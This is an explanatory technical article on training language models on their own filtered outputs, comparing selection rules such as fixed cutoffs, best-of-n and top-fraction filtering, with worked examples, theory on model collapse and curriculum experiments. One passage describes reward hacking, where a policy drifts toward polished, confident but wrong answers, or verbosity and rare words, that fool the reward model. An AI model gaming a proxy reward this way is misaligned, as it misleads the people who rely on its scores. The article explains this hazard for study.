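# Choosing which self-generated samples to train on: fixed, rising and falling cutoffs in iterative alignment training

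## How a model is trained on its own filtered outputs

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text. It writes an answer by repeatedly drawing a fragment according to these probabilities and adding it to the text, so answering the same prompt again usually produces a different answer. Many training methods make use of the fact that some of these answers are better than others. The developer has the model write several answers to each of a large set of prompts, scores them, discards the poor ones, trains the model on the rest, and repeats the procedure with the improved model. Nobody has to write the training answers by hand, but the developer has to decide how strict the filter should be and whether it should stay that strict once the model has improved.

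The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for anything that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. Here the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole answer. One pass of sampling, filtering and training is called a round. *B-STaR* (Zeng, Huang et al., 2024) splits the round into generating, rewarding and improving.

The scores in the rewarding step can come from a reward model, a second model trained to grade answers, usually on human judgements about which of two answers is better. In mathematics and programming, they can come from simpler checks, such as comparing the final answer with a key or running the code against tests. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects an answer, so a reward model with a cutoff is also a verifier. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds some less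 obvious kinds: a majority vote among the model's own answers, a set of written principles, and the model itself acting as judge.

The improving step is normally plain fine-tuning, which adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) so that it assigns a higher probability to the texts in a training set. The calculation is the same whether people or the model wrote those texts. In its simplest form, it doesn't account for quality, so an answer that passed the filter by luck counts as much as an excellent one. Everything the model learns in that round about good and bad answers therefore comes from the choice of which answers to keep.

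### One prompt, eight answers

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the prompt "A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:15. How long is the journey?" The right answer is 2 hours 35 minutes. A reward model scores each answer from 0 to 1. The scores in this example are invented.

| Answer | Score | Final answer | Cutoff of 0.70 | Best-of-8 | Top quarter | Answer check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
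| A (polished, confident) | 0.92 | 3 h 25 min, wrong | kept | kept | kept | – |
| B | 0.85 | 2 h 35 min, right | kept | – | kept | kept |
| C | 0.78 | 2 h 35 min, right | kept | – | – | kept |
| D | 0.74 | 2 h 25 min, wrong | kept | – | – | – |
| E | 0.66 | 2 h 35 min, right | – | – | – | kept |
| F | 0.52 | 3 h 35 min, wrong | – | – | – | – |
| G (no working shown) | 0.41 | 2 h 35 min, right | – | – | – | kept |
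| H | 0.23 | 1 h 35 min, wrong | – | – | – | – |

A fixed cutoff of 0.70 keeps A to D, two of which are wrong. Best-of-n keeps only the highest-scoring of n answers, which here is A. Top-fraction selection keeps a set share of the highest scorers. With a share of one quarter, it keeps A and B, which implies a cutoff of 0.85. The pass-or-fail check doesn't use the scores and keeps the four right answers, including the terse G. The acceptance rate, the share of answers that a filter keeps, is one half for the fixed cutoff and the pass-or-fail check, one quarter for top-fraction selection, and one eighth for best-of-8.

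Researchers often use "rejection sampling" for this whole family. The term comes from statistics, where it means drawing samples and discarding those that fail a test, but in model training it usually includes the fine-tuning as well. "Best-of-n" also has a second use, in which a deployed system draws n answers and shows the user the best one, with no training. Lambert (2026) keeps this use separate in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

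Which answers survive also depends on whether the filter ranks them within each prompt or across all prompts. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, taking the best answer per prompt keeps every prompt in the training set. Taking the best five answers overall keeps two from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. Ranking across all prompts therefore tends to drop those on which the policy does badly.

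The rules diverge further once the policy improves. Suppose that in the next round eight fresh answers to the train question score 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.73, 0.58 and 0.40. The cutoff of 0.70 now accepts six answers, up from four. The top quarter is still two answers, but the implied cutoff has risen to 0.91. If the developer changes nothing as the policy keeps improving, the first rule rejects fewer and fewer answers, while the second requires ever higher scores. "Tightening" can mean a higher cutoff or a lower acceptance rate, and either can happen without the other. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of the loop on the rising acceptance rate. When the policy improves, more of its answers pass the same filter, so the next round has more data to train on.

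The filter scores answers with a proxy reward, which is meant to stand for their actual quality, the true reward. Answer A shows the main hazard, because it has the highest proxy reward of the eight but is wrong. Reward models often make such mistakes. The one that Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) trained in *RAFT* agreed with the human choice on about 75% of held-out pairs of answers. If the filter keeps favouring polish over correct arithmetic, the policy will drift toward polished errors. This is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises in ways that leave the true reward flat or lower it. Lambert's examples from chat models include verbose, confident but unhelpful answers, and the repetition of rare words that happen to raise the score.

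A common precaution is to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. KL divergence, the usual measure of this movement, compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. It is measured here in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. Dong and colleagues describe an optional penalty of this kind, which lowers an answer's score if the current policy makes that answer much more probable than the original model did.

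### Where the method came from

The loop was used for board games before language models. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced it as expert iteration for the game Hex. The "expert" was a slow search program that played out thousands of continuations before choosing a move, and the "apprentice" was a neural network that chose immediately. The network learned to imitate the search, then steered the next search toward promising moves, which gave it better moves to imitate. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to language models. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and the reasoning was kept whenever the answer was correct. Two versions with reward models followed in 2023. RAFT fine-tunes on the best of K answers per prompt, while *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre,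 Paine and colleagues, 2023) used a reward cutoff and tested the method on machine translation. At the end of that year, *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) simplified ReST back to a pass-or-fail filter under the name ReST-EM. Work on the method continues with *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which audited three rounds of STaR-style training on Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters.

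With all these filters, a problem that the policy never solves adds nothing to the training set, so the loop stalls once the policy stops solving new problems. Zelikman and colleagues encountered this limit early, in STaR. They worked around it by showing the model the correct answer as a hint, asking for reasoning that leads to it, and then training as if there had been no hint. Singh and colleagues tried this method and found that it produced many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning. An answer check is therefore also a proxy, though a better one than most.

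The obvious alternative, online reinforcement learning, continually updates the policy and draws new samples from the updated version. The filtered loop freezes the policy, draws a whole batch from it and only then trains, which takes fewer computing resources and is easier to run. Dong and colleagues point out that RAFT needs to load only one model at a time, while PPO, the standard online algorithm at the time, needs four. Gulcehre and colleagues also found that PPO quickly learned to exploit weaknesses in two automatic translation scores.

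The other difference is that filtering discards rejected answers, while reinforcement learning usually makes them less likely, as Xu and colleagues note. GRPO, a widely used online algorithm, makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for that prompt and less likely if it is below. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that RAFT came surprisingly close to GRPO on mathematics and learned faster at first, but its answers quickly lost variety and GRPO eventually overtook it.

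There is no sharp boundary between training on filtered outputs and reinforcement learning. Zelikman and colleagues show that STaR approximates a standard reinforcement learning update in which wrong answers carry zero weight. Zeng and colleagues observe that the loop becomes an online algorithm if the rounds are short enough and the training state carries over between rounds.

### What a schedule can change

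A schedule is the rule that sets the cutoff, or some other filter setting, in each round. The cutoff gets most of the attention, but the number of samples per prompt matters as much under best-of-n, where going from 8 to 32 cuts the acceptance rate from 1/8 to 1/32. Under an answer check, extra samples don't change the standard, but they give the model more chances to answer hard problems correctly. Xiong and colleagues drew 4 samples per prompt and Zeng and colleagues drew 32, while Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more as typical of successful runs.

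Sampling temperature controls how strongly sampling favours probable text. The eight answers are nearly identical at a low temperature, and they become more varied but contain more mistakes as it rises. Lambert puts the usual range at 0.7 to 1.0. STaR took the model's single most probable answer to each problem instead of sampling.

The developer can also vary the amount of data by capping the answers kept per prompt, mixing in older material or training for longer. STaR's default was 40 training steps in the first round and 20% more in each round after that. Prompt difficulty is another variable, which Liu and colleagues study as an easy-to-hard curriculum. Harder prompts lower the acceptance rate even if the filter doesn't change.

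Methods also differ in which model they fine-tune in each round, a difference that is easy to overlook when comparing schedules. STaR and ReST-EM fine-tune the original model in every round and carry over only the new data. RAFT and ReST continue from the latest policy, so the effects of earlier filters on its parameters remain when the next filter is applied.

### Within one batch or between batches

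A "rising cutoff" can refer to two different procedures. In ReST, the cutoff rises while the batch stays fixed. The model first generates a batch of translations, which Gulcehre and colleagues call a Grow step, and these are added to the original human translations. Several Improve steps then train on this pool, using cutoffs that start above its average reward and rise through values such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Each Improve step continues from the previous step's model but makes smaller parameter updates, because higher cutoffs leave fewer examples and models quickly overfit small datasets. The model generates new samples only at the next Grow step.

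For the first eight answers about the train, whose scores average 0.64, the cutoff might rise from 0.65 to 0.75 to 0.90. The first pass would train on answers A to E, the second on A to C, and the third on A alone. No new answers can be added, so the training set can only shrink. A is used in all three passes and D in only one, so the rising cutoff mostly gives the top-scoring answers more weight, with the most weight in the last pass. If the top-scoring answer is well written but wrong, the last pass trains only on that answer for that prompt.

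Raising the cutoff between fresh batches doesn't necessarily make the filter more selective, because the policy has changed in the meantime. Going from 0.70 in the first round to 0.80 in the second keeps four answers out of eight both times. B-STaR adjusts the cutoff between batches. At the start of each round, it tries combinations of temperature and cutoff on a small subset of the prompts, picks the best by its own measure, and then samples the full set.

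Singh and colleagues note that if rewards are pass-or-fail (0 or 1), any cutoff strictly between the two keeps the same samples, so the first kind of schedule, which repeats the Improve step at a higher cutoff, has no effect. A developer who can only check whether answers are correct has to schedule something other than the cutoff.

### Tighten, relax or stay put

It isn't obvious whether the filter should tighten, relax or stay fixed as the model improves, as an example from Zeng and colleagues shows. Suppose the policy writes 64 answers to a problem and 16 are correct. A filter so strict that it keeps only two answers, both correct, lets in no errors but leaves almost no training data. Keeping all 64 includes every correct answer, along with three wrong ones for each. The best cutoff between these extremes depends on how often the policy is right and how well the scores separate right answers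 from wrong ones, and both change during training.

Filtering too narrowly can do harm that may not show up in average accuracy. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A policy that solves a hard problem one time in eight has about a 66% chance of solving it at least once in eight tries. If training leaves the policy writing the same wrong answer every time, its single-try accuracy on that problem falls by only 12.5 points, but its chance of solving it in eight tries falls to zero, and the next round will have no correct answer to keep.

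In extreme cases, a model that trains repeatedly on its own outputs progressively degrades, which is called model collapse. A filter can hold this off by bringing in information from outside the model, such as an answer key. A model that judges its own outputs has no such outside source, and Tayal and colleagues warn that its biases may grow from round to round. Gulcehre and colleagues kept the human translations in ReST's training data partly to guard against collapse.

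Raising the cutoff over training and lowering it can both seem sensible. A cutoff that was strict in the first round may let mediocre answers through by the fourth, which is a reason to raise it. But a higher cutoff leaves fewer, more similar answers to train on. It also relies more on the reward model's highest scores, where a polished error like A does the most damage. Within a batch, ReST only raises its cutoff, while B-STaR allows its cutoff to fall from one round to the next. Both report gains.

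## What each selection rule does to the model in the ideal case

In a real training run, the effect of the selection rule is mixed with the effects of small samples and imprecise training. Theorists isolate the rule's effect by assuming an ideal case. The developer can draw any number of answers, trains only on those the rule keeps, and ends each round with a policy whose answers have exactly the same distribution as the kept ones.

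The calculations are simplest with ranks instead of scores. An answer's rank, u, is the share of the starting policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher, so an answer with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of them. If no two answers tie, the ranks of the starting policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, whatever scale the reward model uses. A later policy's mean rank is its win rate, the chance that one of its answers outscores one from the starting policy.

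### One round

A cutoff that accepts a share a of the answers keeps those with rank u above 1 − a. Each kept answer becomes 1/a times as probable as before. KL divergence is the average of the log of this ratio over the new policy's answers, so it is log(1/a). The mean rank is 1 − a/2, halfway between the cutoff and the top. Top-fraction selection has the same effect, but the developer sets a directly.

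Best-of-n is gentler because it makes answers near the bottom very rare but never impossible. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n. The winners' ranks therefore have density n·u^(n−1) and mean n/(n+1), and answers near the top become almost n times as probable. The log of the density is log n + (n−1)·log u, and log u averages −1/n over the winners, so the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

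Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, though researchers had long used it as if it were exact. The error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the model's most likely answer, which is negligible for long answers that almost never repeat word for word. For short answers, the error can be large. If a prompt has only two possible answers, both equally likely, best-of-n can at most move all the probability to the better one, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The formula gives 3.17 at n = 64 and keeps growing with n.

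The table applies these formulas to a prompt without ties.

| Rule | Answers drawn per answer kept | KL divergence from the start (nats) | Mean rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Best-of-7 | 7 | 1.09 | 0.875 |
| Top quarter | 4 | 1.39 | 0.875 |
| Best-of-4, three rounds | 4 in each round | 3.17 | 0.985 |
| Top quarter, three rounds | 4 in each round | 4.16 | 0.992 |

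Best-of-4 and the top quarter both keep one answer in four. Best-of-4 keeps the best answer from each random group of four, even when the whole group is weak, so about 32% of its kept answers come from outside the top quarter. The top quarter has a higher mean rank but moves the policy more than twice as far as best-of-4 does. Best-of-7 reaches the same mean rank as the top quarter, 0.875, with less movement. Beirami and colleagues worked out examples in which best-of-n also had a higher win rate than a cutoff at equal KL divergence, and came close to the best achievable rate. They add that the cutoff raises reward more for a given amount of compute.

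*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) connects best-of-n with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF usually maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. With log u as the reward and β = 1/(n−1), this factor is u^(n−1), the same weighting as best-of-n. A log reward penalises bad answers more than it favours good ones. Moving from the middle rank (u = 0.5) to the top (u = 1) raises the reward by 0.69, while falling from the middle to u = 0.1 lowers it by 1.61.

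### Repeated rounds

Best-of-n keeps moving the policy in every round because it compares answers only with others from the current policy. After one round, the chance that an answer ranks below u is u^n. The next round takes the best of n such answers, which makes the chance (u^n)^n. Sessa and colleagues note that t rounds of best-of-n produce the same policy as one round of best-of-n^t, so three rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-64. If n varies between rounds, the values multiply and their order makes no difference, so best-of-2 followed by best-of-8 gives the same policy as best-of-8 followed by best-of-2.

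Three rounds of best-of-4 need 12 draws per training answer, against 64 for the single large step. Sessa and colleagues favour repeating a small n partly for this reason and partly because their method estimates ranks from samples, and a large n raises those estimates, including any error in them, to a high power.

By contrast, the ideal assumptions imply that repeating a fixed cutoff changes nothing after the first round. Suppose the first round trains on answers that score at least 0.70. The new policy writes only such answers, so in the second round everything passes and the training set is identical to what the policy already produces. A sequence of different cutoffs keeps an answer only if it passes all of them, which is the same as passing the highest. Cutoffs of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 therefore produce the same final policy as 0.90 alone, whether they are applied in rising or falling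 order. The falling sequence reaches that policy in the first round and the rising one in the third. An answer check is a cutoff with only two possible scores, so a single round makes every answer correct, as long as the starting policy had some chance of answering correctly.

In the ideal case, it makes no difference whether the cutoff rises or falls. If a schedule helps in practice, the benefit has to come from something the ideal case leaves out.

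Limited data may be one reason that several rounds of training help in practice. Keeping only the top 1/64 of answers in one round discards 63 out of 64, while three rounds that each keep the top quarter of the current answers reach the same cutoff and discard three out of four each time. Imperfect fit may be another reason, since a real policy still writes some answers below the old cutoff, which the next round can reject. Real training also carries over between prompts, so practice on easy problems can make a hard one solvable.

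Errors in the score don't by themselves make the order of the cutoffs matter. If a reward model makes the same mistakes every time, the strictest cutoff still determines the final policy, mistakes included. But if the mistakes are random, repeating an unchanged filter can be worthwhile. For example, if a verifier accepts right answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time, with each check independent, every round triples the odds of a right answer.

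Restarts can also break the equivalence. If each round samples its answers from the starting policy again, only the last cutoff matters. STaR and ReST-EM go back to the original parameters but sample from the latest policy, which makes a difference only if the fit is imperfect.

Finally, the developer may mix in unfiltered data. Suppose 20% of each round's training data is unfiltered output from the starting policy, and the two cutoffs are the starting policy's median score and its 75th percentile. Then 85% of the final policy's answers belong to the original top quarter if the median cutoff comes first, and 81% if it comes second. The share is lower in the second case because the unfiltered data bring back mediocre answers, and the looser cutoff then lets some of them through.

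### Several prompts at once

When there is more than one prompt, the selection rule also determines how much of the training set comes from each. Suppose the policy is right 90% of the time on an easy prompt and 10% of the time on a hard one, and the developer samples the same number of answers to both. If a single cutoff across the whole pool keeps every right answer and rejects every wrong one, 90% of the training set comes from the easy prompt.

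Best-of-4 represents both prompts equally, because it keeps one answer from every group of four. But a group of four answers to the hard prompt includes a correct one only 34% of the time (1 − 0.9^4), so about two thirds of the hard prompt's training answers are wrong. A compromise is to keep the best answer from each group only if it is correct. This excludes all wrong answers, but 74% of the training set then comes from the easy prompt and 26% from the hard one.

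The mix also changes as the policy improves. Once the pass rates reach 0.95 and 0.30, the same cutoff gives a split of 76 to 24. A fixed filter therefore shifts training toward harder prompts without a schedule, provided the policy can already solve them sometimes.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what such choices optimise when training takes small steps. Counting every correct answer equally maximises the average pass rate. Averaging the correct answers within each prompt first, and skipping prompts that have none, maximises something close to the average log of the pass rate. On a log scale, going from 10% to 20% is worth as much as going from 45% to 90%. With four samples per prompt, their formula weights a small improvement on the hard prompt about three times as heavily as an equal improvement on the easy prompt.

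Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the log. They point out that a sufficiently expressive model, fully optimised, puts all its probability on correct answers either way. The 90/10 split does no harm in the ideal case, where the policy fits each prompt separately, but it matters when prompts have to share limited training steps or model capacity.

### Choosing among K samples

People asked to pick the best of several outputs sometimes pick the second best. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a training loop built on such choices, with image generators as the motivating case. Midjourney offers four images per request, users enlarge the one they like, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged images. Anyone who trains a new generator on JourneyDB is, perhaps unintentionally,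 training it on outputs that users have filtered.

In their model, the policy produces K samples and a chooser picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the sample's reward. The next policy matches the distribution of the chosen samples. The new probability of a sample x is its old probability times H(x), which is K times the average chance that x is chosen over K−1 other draws. Since that chance is below 1, no sample can become more than K times as probable in one round, so a small K limits how fast the policy can change.

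Suppose half of the outputs are good and half are poor, and e^r is 3 for a good output and 1 for a poor one. With K = 2, the share of good outputs rises from 50% to 63%, 74% and 84% over three rounds. With a very large K, the odds of a good output triple each round, so the share rises to 75%, 90% and 96%. The random verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones gives the same results as a very large K, because it is also three times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one.

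Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least (K−1)/K times its variance, divided by its highest possible value. The guaranteed gain therefore shrinks toward zero as the outputs' rewards become more alike. Training on the selected outputs reduces this variance, which in the example with a large K falls from 1 to 0.36 by the time 90% of the outputs are good.

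In the limit, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, provided that the starting policy had some chance of producing them. Ferbach and colleagues describe this as a loss of diversity and a collapse to the highest-reward samples. How much diversity is lost depends on the reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, every correct solution survives, however unusual, and the correct solutions keep their original proportions relative to each other. If every output has a different score, only the highest-scoring one survives. When real training with a correct-or-wrong reward narrows the range of correct solutions, the selection rule alone doesn't explain it.

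As K grows, t rounds of this loop also give the same policy as RLHF with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/t, so the penalties for the first three rounds are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Repeated best-of-4 corresponds to penalties of 1/3, 1/15 and 1/63, although its reward is the log of the rank rather than r. Both loops in effect relax the penalty in every round, but best-of-n does so much faster. To keep the model near the starting policy, a developer therefore has to limit the number of rounds or change the training data.

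Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the generator ended up producing almost only airplanes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. The class shares grew more and more unequal even though this reward favours no class explicitly, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

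### Mixing in reference data

The usual remedy is to add reference data in every round, either real data or samples from the original model. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r still ends up higher than in the reference data. They also prove a limit on how far the policy can drift, but it holds only if reference data makes up more than (K−1)/K of the training data, which is 75% for K = 4. At 80%, the KL divergence from the reference stays below 1.39 in every round. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with the confidence reward, training on two-thirds real data kept the class shares roughly even while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

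Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) allow for choosers who are inconsistent and differ from one another in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*. They show that the policy converges to a single limit wherever it starts if the share of reference data is above the same (K−1)/K threshold. For finite K, it is an open question whether the policy also converges with less reference data. For unlimited K, any positive share is enough if the reference data include some top-scoring outputs. Applying their equations to the example with good and poor outputs gives a limit of 86% good outputs when 20% of the data comes from the original policy, and 68% when half does.

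Zhao and colleagues also find that the loop without reference data is sensitive to tiny differences in reward. If two outputs tie for the highest reward, both remain indefinitely in their original proportions. If one of them gains even a thousandth of a point, it eventually displaces the other completely. Reference data remove this sensitivity but lower the final reward.

Repeated best-of-n behaves similarly. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes its endpoint as the equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to score at least as high as the other. Without any pull toward the original policy, the equilibrium contains only top-scoring answers. With such a pull, the game includes a KL penalty and the final policy stays closer to the original. The paper creates this pull by multiplying powers of the original and new policies' probabilities and rescaling,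 rather than by adding reference data to the training set.

### Conflicting and changing preferences

All of these results assume one fixed reward. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, reply to Ferbach and colleagues that a loop can preserve variety without reference data if the choosers disagree. For each choice, their procedure uses one of two rewards, the first with probability q and the second otherwise. If the two rewards favour clearly different outputs, the policy settles on a mixture in which the share of outputs favoured by the first reward is close to q. Averaging the two rewards into one score, instead of picking one at random each time, would bring back the single-reward case and its collapse.

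However, each reward still gives some support to the outputs that the other favours, which Falahati and colleagues call leakage. For example, suppose there are two kinds of output, K is very large, and each chooser gives the kind it favours three times the weight of the other. If a share q of the choosers favours the first kind, that kind ends up as 2q − 0.5 of the outputs. An even split among choosers produces an even split among outputs, but a 70/30 split produces 90/10, and at 75/25 the kind favoured by the minority disappears. If choosers give their favoured kind 20 times the weight, a 70/30 split produces 72/28.

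The experiments in Falahati and colleagues follow this pattern, but variety survived only when the choosers were almost evenly divided. On CIFAR-10, they measured variety by the entropy of the class shares, which is 0 if all images belong to one class and 2.30 if all ten classes are equally common. The entropy was 0.03 with one preference, 0.04 with two preferences split 70/30, 1.10 with two equally frequent preferences, and 1.69 with five equally frequent preferences. They also trained GPT-2, a small language model, with two target lengths for its texts. The lengths stayed more varied when the targets were further apart.

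The disagreement also has to last. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers users whose taste drifts toward whatever the model shows them. Without reference data, any kind of output can take over completely if the model and its users initially favor it strongly enough. In the paper's CIFAR-10 runs, users who initially preferred airplanes drove the airplane share from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and users who initially preferred cats did the same for cats. When 90% of each training batch was real data, the class shares stayed close to even under both initial preferences.

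Wei and colleagues also prove that, with enough reference data, the model reaches the same final state wherever it starts. With the settings of their own experiments, however, the proof requires that less than about one part in ten billion of the training data be the model's own output, while the experiments used one part in ten. They acknowledge that the constants in the proof are worst-case values, so the support for realistic mixtures comes from the experiments.

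### When the model's own probability is the score

Some methods use no outside judge. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which an answer's reward is the log of its probability under the current policy. Each round maximises this reward minus a KL penalty, weighted by β, that keeps the new policy close to the current one. The RLHF solution for this reward raises every answer's probability to the power 1 + 1/β in each round (squaring it when β = 1), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

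Suppose the policy gives three answers to a question probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Squaring and rescaling these gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. After three rounds, the first answer has a probability of 0.98 and the second less than 0.02, whether or not the first answer is right.

Fu and colleagues measure progress by how much probability the policy gives to its own most likely answer. They prove that, with enough samples, the influence of an unconfident starting model fades exponentially over the rounds. This guarantees self-consistency, since neither the reward nor the measure of progress refers to a correct answer. They also cite experiments in which such rewards beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. That result is plausible where the model's most likely answer is usually right. Where that answer is wrong, every round makes the right answer rarer, so a developer who later filters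 samples with an answer key will find fewer correct ones to keep.

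## What theory says when data are limited and the verifier errs

With unlimited samples and a policy that fits them exactly, a rising series of cutoffs gives the same result as a falling one. In practice, a round may keep only a few thousand answers, and the filter that chooses them can be wrong. Theorists have started to study these conditions. Most of their results on schedules concern how many answers a round should keep and how hard its questions should be, but some of their formulas are also relevant to how strict the filter should be.

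### How much data a cutoff leaves

Liu and colleagues analyse a round in which the policy answers a set of questions, the filter keeps the answers that score at least τ, and training picks the model that makes the kept answers most probable. With k kept answers, the new policy's average reward is very likely to be at least

τ × [1 − (Z/α) × √(2·log(M/p)/k)].

Here Z is the acceptance rate averaged over all questions, α is the acceptance rate on the hardest question, M is the number of candidate models that training chooses between, and p is the chance that the guarantee fails. A higher cutoff raises τ but shrinks the bracket, because it leaves fewer answers and usually lowers the acceptance rate most on the hardest questions.

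Suppose there are 10,000 questions with one answer each, and 2·log(M/p) is 20. A cutoff of 0.7 that accepts 40% of answers overall and 20% on the hardest questions guarantees an average reward of at least 0.60. A cutoff of 0.9 that accepts 10% overall and 2% on the hardest questions guarantees only 0.26. The developer can let the policy try each question several times and keep the first answer that meets the cutoff. If the cutoff of 0.7 accepts 60% of answers to half the questions and 20% of answers to the other half, four attempts per question raise the guarantee from 0.60 to 0.65.

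For pass-or-fail rewards, each round's guarantee depends on the pass rate from the round before. If the current pass rate is x, the next one is at least about 1 − γ − b/√x, where γ is the share of questions that are unusually hard for the policy and b is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. The exact formula includes a small correction for chance variation in how many answers pass. Because b/√x shrinks as x rises, a higher pass rate in one round raises the guaranteed minimum for the next.

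With γ = 0.05 and b = 0.2, a policy that starts at a 30% pass rate is guaranteed to reach at least 58% after one round, 69% after two and 71% after three, and the guarantee then stays at 71%. Four times as many questions would halve b and raise this limit to 84%. A policy that starts at 90% is guaranteed only 74% after the next round, and one that starts below 5% isn't guaranteed any improvement. A policy without a guarantee of improvement won't necessarily get worse, but some policies did in the experiments.

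Liu and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for the length of the shortest path between two points in a network it was given a description of. They built versions of the task on which the model's starting accuracy ranged from 6% to 78%. On the easiest versions, accuracy fell gradually over the training rounds. On the hardest, it was unstable and sometimes fell to zero for at least one path length. On versions of intermediate difficulty, it rose, mostly in the first two rounds.

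They found a similar pattern on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, and on problems from the easy part of DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of generated exercises. The table shows accuracy in per cent before training and after three rounds.

| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | DeepMind, before | DeepMind, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.0 | 2.7 | 18.9 | 36.1 |
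| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.1 | 5.6 | 37.0 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.4 | 13.6 | 55.9 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1 | 20.2 | 74.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5 | 30.7 | 85.1 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 97.9 | 96.7 |

The two Llama models gained nothing on GSM8K but about 17 points each on the easier exercises, so the match between model and questions seems to matter more than the model itself. The losses in the table are at most 1.2 points.

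The number of questions had a clearer effect. With 600 GSM8K questions per round, Qwen3-8B fell from 27.5% to 21.6% in the first round and recovered to only 23.5% after the third. With 2,400 questions it reached 30.7%, and 32.9% with 16 attempts per question. So a filter that keeps too few answers can make the model worse even if every kept answer is correct.

### From easy questions to hard ones

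When an answer check selects the samples, the developer can schedule the questions instead of the cutoff. Liu and colleagues compare two plans that use the same number of questions per round. The curriculum starts with only the easiest questions and moves up one difficulty level each round. The alternative uses an equal mixture of all levels in every round.

Easy questions yield more correct answers early on, when the policy is weakest. If what the policy learns carries over, it then does better on the next level than it would have at the start, so that level also yields more data. The benefit depends on the gap between levels. If the gap is very small, the curriculum is nearly the same as the mixture. If it is very large, training on one level doesn't prepare the policy for the next, and too few of its answers pass.

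The theorem shows that the curriculum has the higher guaranteed pass rate on the full mixture of questions when the gaps are moderate and fairly predictable and there are enough questions. Below a critical number of questions, the range of starting policies for which the curriculum has the better guarantee collapses. Since the theorem compares only guarantees, it doesn't prove that the curriculum's actual pass rate is higher.

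In the shortest-path experiments, the curriculum's advantage was usually largest when the gaps in difficulty between levels were moderate. With three levels and a 60% pass rate on the easiest, moderate gaps range from pass rates of about 52% and 48% on the other two levels to about 42% and 35%. For policies whose initial pass rates were 35% to 55%, the curriculum in most cases began to beat the mixture at 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round.

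Liu and colleagues also tested partial curricula on DeepMind Mathematics, in which each round favours one difficulty level but includes some questions from the others. A partial curriculum gave the best result on nine of the ten question types they report. On problems that add and subtract several numbers, drawing about 87% of each round's questions from the favoured level beat an equal mixture by 17 points, while drawing all of them from that level beat it by 11. On finding the nearest integer root, a 60% share beat the equal mixture by 2.5 points, but a 100% share did 6.6 points worse than the mixture. They left out question types where the levels barely differed in difficulty or the curriculum made little difference, so the ten aren't a neutral sample.

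### Growing the training set

Under a fixed filter, the training set stops growing once nearly every answer passes. In *Spend Wisely*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) asked how fast it should grow when the total budget is fixed. Their filter keeps each sample with a probability equal to its reward, which lies between 0 and 1, instead of applying a cutoff.

In the simplest case, the policy samples numbers from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance σ². The reward is exp(−x²/(2κ²)), which is highest at zero and falls off more steeply when κ is small. Training sets the new mean to the average of the kept numbers. Each round of selection divides the mean's distance from zero by 1 + σ²/κ², but averaging a limited number of samples adds a random error.

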